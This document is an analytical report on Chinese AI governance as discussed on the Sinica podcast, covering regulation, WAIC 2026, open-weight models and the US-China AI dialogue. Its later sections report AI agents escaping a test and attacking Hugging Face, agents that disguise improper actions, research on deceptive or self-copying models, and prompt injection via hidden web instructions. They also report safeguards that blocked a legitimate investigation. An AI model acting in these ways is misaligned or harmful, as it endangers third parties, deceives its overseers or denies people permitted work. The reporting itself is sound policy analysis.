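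In The Innovator's *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*, Zhang described the state's methods as "grow, govern, and guard". Growing a market means finding customers for it. Cities gave electric cars free parking and organised test drives, and Shenzhen now has humanoid robots directing traffic. Governing means setting rules for the companies that join, such as a requirement to pay suppliers within 60 days. Guarding means keeping data, talent, technology and capital from leaking abroad. The government forced Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, and has reportedly held the passports of leading researchers.

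China's efforts to guard its AI technology could eventually conflict with its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) recounts that the heads of Chinese laboratories said they felt no pressure to close their models. However, there were public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

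Zhang's best AI example is DeepSeek. China's National AI Fund bought less than 0.3% of the company but was the only investor to receive voting rights, which even Tencent did not get. She interprets this as a sign that the government wants DeepSeek to work well on Chinese chips, which would increase demand for them and lower their cost. DeepSeek has optimised its latest model to run on domestic chips. Zhang also said there was very little public information about what happens behind the investment, so the government's motive is her inference.

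The episode's summary calls law the "sixth layer" of the AI stack. The usual five layers are energy, chips, data centres, models and applications, each depending on those below it. The idea of a sixth layer grew out of Zhang's research on physical AI, meaning machines that act in the real world, such as robotaxis and humanoid robots. According to the summary, Beijing regulates generative AI lightly, but physical AI is "a different species entirely".

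A company can release a chatbot without waiting for a new law, but it can't run thousands of driverless taxis until someone decides who is responsible for their traffic violations. In 2022, Shenzhen made the owners and managers of operating companies responsible for accidents, according to the Lowy Institute. In August 2026, the national legislature began reviewing a law that would hold carmakers or importers responsible for traffic violations by cars driving themselves, as Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same progression from local pilots to national standards. Chinese authorities released the first national standards for humanoid robots in March 2026, before the robots had reached a mass market. The standards cover parts, testing, safety and ethics,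 and UTS (2026) expected them to speed up adoption by making components easier to combine.

Zhang's 2024 paper offers one explanation of how rules that include a licence can still be called light. She argued that the generative AI measures mattered mainly as a signal that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. The government invests in AI companies, buys their products and supplies them with data, so it has little reason to be strict. She also thought the measures gave the public little real protection. Schaefer had argued on Sinica that the consumer protections were genuine, and the CAC's later cases over facial data and labelling support that view. But approvals at a rate of 250 or more a month support Zhang's larger argument that Beijing wants the industry to grow. The rules restrict political content heavily but leave companies a great deal of commercial freedom if they keep their chatbots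 away from forbidden subjects.

### The crackdown of 2021

Both theories have to account for the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. The published chapter list for Xue's episode includes the question of whether it was a "failure of the model, or agility of a different kind". The crackdown was quick, but it does badly by Xue's other criteria, since regulators acted after the companies had become enormous, treated them as adversaries and used some of the heaviest tools available. Calling it agile would mean applying the term to any government that moves fast.

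Xue could reasonably reply that the crackdown shows what happens when regulators wait too long. Martin Chorzempa, who studies Chinese finance at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, gave an account that would support this reply in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026). He traced Beijing's approach to AI, including registration and quiet supervision of the laboratories, to lessons from the boom and crackdown in financial technology. By his account, officials learned to watch an industry from the beginning so that they would not have to crack down on it later. Xue could use this to defend agile governance as a policy for AI, but he would have to accept that China did not govern technology that way before.

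Zhang's case is more complicated because her own earlier work is the best evidence against the optimistic reading. In her 2024 book *High Wire*, she modelled Chinese regulation as a pyramid of top leaders, regulators, companies and the people who use their platforms. In The Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope*, she discussed the system's three traits: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She called the book mostly "very critical" of China's model of governance. She wrote in her 2024 paper that the crackdown moved faster than American or European regulators could have, and that it frightened investors and discouraged new companies from entering consumer technology.

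In 2026 she counted tight hierarchy and low resistance to the government among the strengths that make the platform state work. Both sets of evidence can be right, because a government that can build a national network of data centres without a court case can also close an industry without one, but her verdict has changed. The summary of the Sinica episode even lists "overshooting" as a deliberate strategy, borrowed from control theory, for nudging an industry in the right direction.

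This makes the theory hard to test. If a flood of new companies, a wave of bankruptcies and a sudden crackdown are all part of the design, it's hard to say what would count as a mistake. Lizzi Lee raised the same objection on Sinica in 2021 to the idea that a "red thread" connected Beijing's measures. The examples also come mostly from industries where China won. A fair test would include private tutoring and consumer internet companies, where the state suddenly changed the rules and many of those involved never recovered.

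### One chatbot, three sets of rules

A company that releases a new general-purpose chatbot in late 2026 faces quite different demands in the three places.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | The CAC must approve the filing | None | None at federal level |
| Documents | Evidence on 31 categories of risk | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | In California, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model from the largest developers |
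| Political content | Must uphold "core socialist values" | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Labels | Visible and hidden | Users must know they are dealing with AI, and output needs a machine-readable mark | No general federal rule; some states require disclosure |
| Main threat afterwards | Orders to correct the service or take it offline | Fines | Lawsuits and action by state authorities |

The European column is based on the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under its original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could fine their makers from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission, test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

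The US federal government has moved away from AI rules without replacing those of the states. An executive order of December 2025 proposed to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. But Congress had not overridden the state laws by mid-2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. American companies therefore launch products without prior approval, and courts judge them afterward. Tesla, for example, was ordered to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The Lowy Institute contrasts that case with Shenzhen's advance rules.

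Of the three, China is the strictest when a company releases a model to the public. The EU can be stricter if the company never does. China's generative AI measures exempt internal tools, whereas the EU's AI Act also covers private uses that affect people's lives, such as screening job applicants. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI mainly for its influence over the public, while the EU regulates it mainly for the risk to individuals.

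### Comprehensive, patchwork and modular

The published summary of Xue's episode contrasts the EU's comprehensive law with a patchwork of American rules and China's "modular, adaptive approach". Chinese lawyers describe their system in similar terms. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls it "small-incision" legislation, with a separate rule for each technology or risk. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) likewise favored rapid responses to concrete problems over a single law.

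The European example supports Xue's worry about pace. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which had not yet taken effect. But a comprehensive law can also leave room for revision. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes and for codes of practice that officials can update without amending the Act itself.

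China's AI rules are less orderly than the word "modular" suggests. The CAC runs two slightly overlapping registration systems for generative tools, and Schaefer left the differences between them out of her paper to keep it simple. This might look like the patchwork that companies face across the 50 American states, but one central agency wrote most of China's rules and can make them fit together, while no one in the United States currently has that power over the states. China's approach may also change, because the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 names comprehensive AI legislation as a priority.

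Kuo also asked whether agile governance could work in a liberal democracy. Zhang, discussing the platform state, has said that the Chinese playbook "wouldn't work at all" in America or Europe. The playbook needs a disciplined bureaucracy, little resistance, control over land, finance and information, and a huge domestic market. Even Vietnam, which can also act quickly from the top down, lacks such a large market.

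Xue's proposal is more modest, and parts of it already exist in democracies. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling and Ma (2025) classify AI governance in the EU as paternalistic control, in the United States as a night watchman's care, and in both China and Britain as regulation as a partner. If they are right about Britain, a government doesn't need a one-party state to cooperate with companies and revise rules frequently.

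A partnership between government and companies works differently when the government can ruin the companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* describes a largely non-coercive collaboration in which the Chinese government invests, regulates and buys. Zhang's *High Wire* describes a large imbalance of power, which Chinese technology companies have been well aware of since 2021. A democratic government that adopted Xue's friendly manner without that threat would run a greater risk of letting companies write their own rules. It would need courts, reporters and legislators to check the companies, and these are some of the things that slow regulation down.

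They also slow down the technology. Xue has described California officials who thought driverless trucks were ready for the motorway but expected little progress because the drivers' unions were opposed. Zhang said that if a Waymo robotaxi hit a cat, the story would be in the *New York Times* and turn people against driverless cars, whereas China's state-controlled media spare its companies that kind of publicity. The lack of such coverage may help explain why robotaxis spread faster in China, but it also deprives Chinese regulators of the early warnings that an agile system is supposed to act on.

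## AI safety and international governance in the episodes of 2025 and 2026

Every July, Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference (WAIC), where China presents its position on how the world should govern artificial intelligence. Sinica's 2025 episode on the conference dealt with China's bid to shape global rules. Its 2026 episode also discussed the risk that people could lose control of AI systems, and the AI talks that Beijing and Washington planned for that September.

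### A proposal for a world AI body

Kuo's guests on the Sinica Podcast (2025) were Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who had attended the conference, and Ryan Cunningham, whose firm Edgerunner Ventures invests in companies that apply AI in the real economy. Premier Li Qiang had just proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Kuo called "nothing less than a new multilateral body". Kuo wanted to work out how much of China's AI strategy was rhetoric. He was also cautious about the conference's own figures, saying that companies had "supposedly" signed $2.3 billion in deals.

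China had already tried to launch international rules at the World Internet Conference, which began in the town of Wuzhen in 2014 and was a loose model for WAIC. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, the organisers pushed a declaration under guests' hotel doors in the middle of the night and planned to count anyone who had not objected by morning as a signatory. The foreign guests objected vehemently, and the organisers gave up. Sheehan thinks WAIC has handled such efforts much better.

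### Xi's speech and the launch of WAICO

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the conference in person for the first time and gave his most extensive speech on AI so far. Kuo discussed it in Beijing with Triolo and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese data and cybersecurity policy at Johns Hopkins University. According to the published notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), they thought domestic reasons for Xi's appearance mattered as much as geopolitical ones. They also looked for the phrases that officials would use. Sheehan explains that such phrases matter because quoting Xi helps officials in regulatory fights and scientists applying for large grants.

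Xi opened by crediting the United States as the birthplace of the field, which surprised both Kuo and Sheehan. He then announced that WAICO now existed, based in Shanghai with 29 founding members. He promised that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

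Sacks and Triolo were sceptical about delivery, according to the notes. Sheehan had similar doubts, saying that the Chinese word for the training places suggests 5,000 people, not 5,000 courses, so the programme could be very modest. He also expected less follow-through than on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, because the economy is now weaker and the government has less money.

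Even if China delivered everything it offered, this would do little for AI safety, because none of the offers involves testing a dangerous model or limiting its release. The training, applications and storm warnings could be valuable to a poor country. They also fit China's message, repeated for more than three years, that it helps others build AI while the United States shuts them out. Xi called for common rules and technical standards "at an early date" but did not say what they should require.

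### Two words that change in translation

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". In English-language AI policy, safety usually means keeping a system from causing harm, while security means protecting it from attackers or protecting the state from its enemies. Sheehan finds that official translators switch between the two without much logic. In one paragraph of the speech, Xi wanted AI to be "secure and controllable" and then objected to countries that overstretch "national security". "Safe" would be at least as natural in the first phrase, but only "security" works in the second.

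Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China read out a different English version of the speech on her firm's podcast, which belongs to Sinica's network. Her version and Sheehan's notes on the Chinese text show how much the speech's meaning in English depends on the translator.

| Official English | Closer or alternative reading | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" | "how can safety be guaranteed?" | The worry becomes harm from the algorithm's decisions, where "security" suggests an attack |
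| "strengthen the line of security" | Establish a safety "bottom line" | A defence against threats becomes a minimum standard |
| "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | Equal emphasis on development and *ānquán* | A promise about safety becomes a balance between safety and growth |
| "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve | A routine promise becomes one tied to the speed of the technology |

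The official English version makes Xi sound more committed to safety in one place and less urgent in another. The Chinese gives development equal weight, but the English line about "great emphasis" doesn't show this, so someone could quote it as evidence that China puts safety first. The line on "loss of control" could be quoted to dismiss Xi's remarks as boilerplate, because the English drops the link between faster technology and faster safeguards.

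*Kěkòng*, "controllable", is harder because readers can misunderstand it even though the translation is correct. In Sheehan's account of AI policy, the word referred vaguely in the 2010s to the state's control over the technology, from chips to software. In the early 2020s officials also began to write explicitly about humanity losing control of AI, and now they use the word for industrial systems as well. Schaefer uses "controllability" for another concern, whether Beijing can keep valuable technology from leaving the country. In AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, Sheehan recalled a state newspaper headline to the effect that AI must be controllable, and that people's anxiety about it must be controlled too.

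Xi said in the speech that AI must always remain "under human control", which Sheehan identifies as the standard Chinese phrase for humanity's control over AI as a whole. He believes it first appeared in the 2021 ethical norms from the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs. The meaning of "loss of control", at the end of the speech, is less clear, because officials have also used the term for factory systems that go wrong. Sheehan still found it a striking way to end a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign business.

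### From deepfakes to loss of control

Sacks and Triolo said that China's safety community had moved from bias and deepfakes towards loss of control and the risk of AI helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The published research supports them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a report on a two-week trip, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz cites a database kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It recorded a couple of Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, on subjects including deception, models that copy themselves, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Labenz loosely estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, which suggests the gap is severalfold at most.

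Xi's language has also changed. In April 2025 he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018 and called for new laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone a week before the Shanghai speech, from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

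Sceptics think that foreigners are reading their own worries into Chinese documents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. This is a serious argument, because *ānquán* includes the security of the political system and the CAC began as a supervisor of online content. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about harmful content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering. Xi's calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response may therefore not refer to shutting down a runaway model, as a safety researcher might assume.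 On this view, the Chinese "AI safety" standards that Western observers treat as evidence of a shared concern are partly about censorship.

The standards are also mixed on the newer dangers. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, mentions "catastrophic risks" from misuse. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that an official arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out the other weapons risks and cyberattacks. It also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

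Companies have done the least. Labenz, who wanted to rebut the claim that China doesn't care about safety, conceded that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of that difference, and that the rest of the American industry is much more like China's. Only five of the ten Chinese companies he discussed publish safety evaluations. Several signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for dangerous capabilities but never did. Labenz guessed that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job. That is plausible, but if the government's standards give loss of control a low priority, neither the companies nor the government are setting adequate standards for that risk.

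Labenz said that interpreting "loss of control" as only social control is incomplete, and the research papers support him, since a study of whether a model can copy itself onto another computer would be of no use to a censor. The sceptics are still right about much of what regulators test and enforce. The change that Sacks and Triolo described is therefore real among researchers and in Xi's speeches, but it has affected companies only slightly.

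In early 2024 Sheehan asked Chinese policy specialists to rank seven AI risks, and they put the effect on jobs sixth. By early 2025 some of them had changed their minds, which he called perhaps the biggest single shift in how China sees AI risk. The change was partly due to a controversy over Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, where a taxi company complained publicly about lost livelihoods and one of the cars then hit a pedestrian. Chinese labour mediators have since declared that an employer can't dismiss someone merely because AI can do the work.

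### Open-weight models

Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3 model during the week of the 2026 conference and promised to release its weights, the model's trained parameters. According to the notes, the guests called it the fourth arguably frontier-class Chinese release in a month. They also discussed Washington's reported options for keeping such models out of the American market, including a company blacklist and supply-chain powers, and thought none of them suited the problem.

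Beijing also had doubts about releasing model weights. Schaefer discussed reports that the Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. She thought officials were weighing one benefit against two risks. The benefit was that cheap models that customers can run themselves have given China its best chance in 15 years to spread its technology, in a market where American companies hardly compete. The first risk was that a company cannot recall released weights if someone finds a dangerous flaw, whereas it can withdraw a closed model the same day. The second was that a foreign company might extract technology from the weights that China would rather keep.

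Events that month illustrated her first two points. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2, which did not refuse.

Xi devoted one line to encouraging open source. Schaefer took its prominence in the speech as a sign that China had no intention of retreating. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, and noticed that Xi ended with an old saying about adapting to changed circumstances. Schaefer also predicted a sharp increase in regulation, which makes their readings closer than they first appear. She guessed that China would let people use a new model online at once but delay the download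 until the weights had passed a security assessment or received a licence. If the Commerce Ministry used its export controls for this, as it does for rare earths, it would have to decide whether posting a file online counts as an export.

Labenz offered another explanation of why Chinese officials had been relaxed. Their rules apply more to the service the public uses than to the underlying model. The officials also believe they could recall a dangerous model within China by pressing cloud providers, removing the downloads and perhaps finding hidden operators by their electricity use. If Schaefer is right that released weights cannot be recalled, that confidence seems excessive even within China. Labenz objected that no other government has these powers, so China would be releasing a model that only it had any hope of recalling. A pathogen designed abroad with the model's help could spread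 to China.

### Agents and the question of who is in charge

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a trip or changing files, which raises problems that rules on content and labels don't cover. The July guests discussed a ByteDance and ZTE phone with a built-in agent, and a new CAC initiative on trust and interoperability between agents. Chinese internet companies have kept users inside "super-apps" that combine chat, payments and shopping. An agent in the phone's operating system can move between apps and see what is in them. This disrupts that business and doesn't fit privacy rules written for companies that each collect data for their own purposes.

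Chinese users had already taken up OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of web pages with hidden instructions that could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and mentions of it passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers also found agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguised improper actions as legitimate ones.

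Several agencies reacted quickly, and none was clearly in charge. Sacks and Triolo asked whether AI safety in China belonged to the CAC, to the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, or to some new body, and left the question open. The CAC has the most practice; Labenz heard that it speaks to companies every week and sometimes every day. But other agencies also have roles. The Commerce Ministry would control exports of model weights. Ding (2026) reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety evaluations and invites companies to register for them. The CAC also runs the conference in Wuzhen, while the city of Shanghai leads WAIC and the Foreign Ministry handles WAIC's international side. Sheehan believes that this rivalry between agencies affects how ministries take part.

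The guests thought the United States had no clear answer either, which would matter in the talks planned for September.

### Two complaints about the American debate

Two other speakers on Sinica in 2026 disagreed with the usual American framing of AI. The journalist Robert Wright argued that the race between the United States and China crowds out safety. Alondra Nelson, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, argued that American debate focuses more on speculative risks than on present harms.

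Sacks and Triolo described a mechanism that would support Wright's argument. When each government treats AI as a matter of national security, money and attention go to security, and people working on trust and safety get less of both. Labenz also complained that in the United States, saying "but China" can end almost any argument over a safety rule. His counterexample was China itself, which chose to hold back its companies' chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards, although everyone there knew that ChatGPT was ahead.

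Nelson spoke at an April conference at Johns Hopkins that Kuo broadcast as Sinica Podcast's *The China Debate We're Not Having* (2026). The moderator, Henry Farrell, said that he had read science fiction as a young man and never expected ideas like the singularity, a point at which machines outgrow human understanding, to become central to American policy debate. Nelson traced them to Silicon Valley's culture and long history of eccentric ideas, some of which had led to excellent software and new kinds of company.

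Chinese priorities are closer to Nelson's than to those of the American AI labs. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued AI companion rules that ban virtual partners for minors. A Chinese professor seemed puzzled when Labenz asked whether colleagues discussed the probability of human extinction over lunch. But Nelson's division between speculative and present harms soon became outdated. Three months after she spoke, agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, so loss of control on that scale is now a present harm, even if extinction remains speculative.

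Wright and Nelson would also judge any talks between the two governments differently. Wright's argument suggests looking mainly at whether the talks slow or soften the race, while Nelson's suggests looking at what they do for people AI is already hurting.

### The US-China dialogue

In July, Sacks and Triolo discussed the US-China AI dialogue planned for September. According to the notes, they thought China's top grievance was Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. They also thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, made the talks feel like a last, best chance.

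The talks took place as one item in a trade negotiation. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of talks under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a regular dialogue, hold the next round in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

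The two governments gave the dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still used "AI".

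A more useful disagreement would be over what counts as an incident. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, people close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that the specifics would wait until November. The commentary proposes that the two sides first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The commentary also mentions models that escape, which is good evidence that "loss of control" in Chinese policy writing can mean what a Western safety researcher means by it.

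*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similar aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert. Someone has to answer the hotline, so the unsettled question of who is responsible for AI safety in each country has become a practical problem.

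Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" is a weak word, since it could mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when a machine recommends it.

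On 24 November Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The commentary's photo caption still listed the next round of the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced that round since, and Sinica does not appear to have devoted a later episode to the talks.
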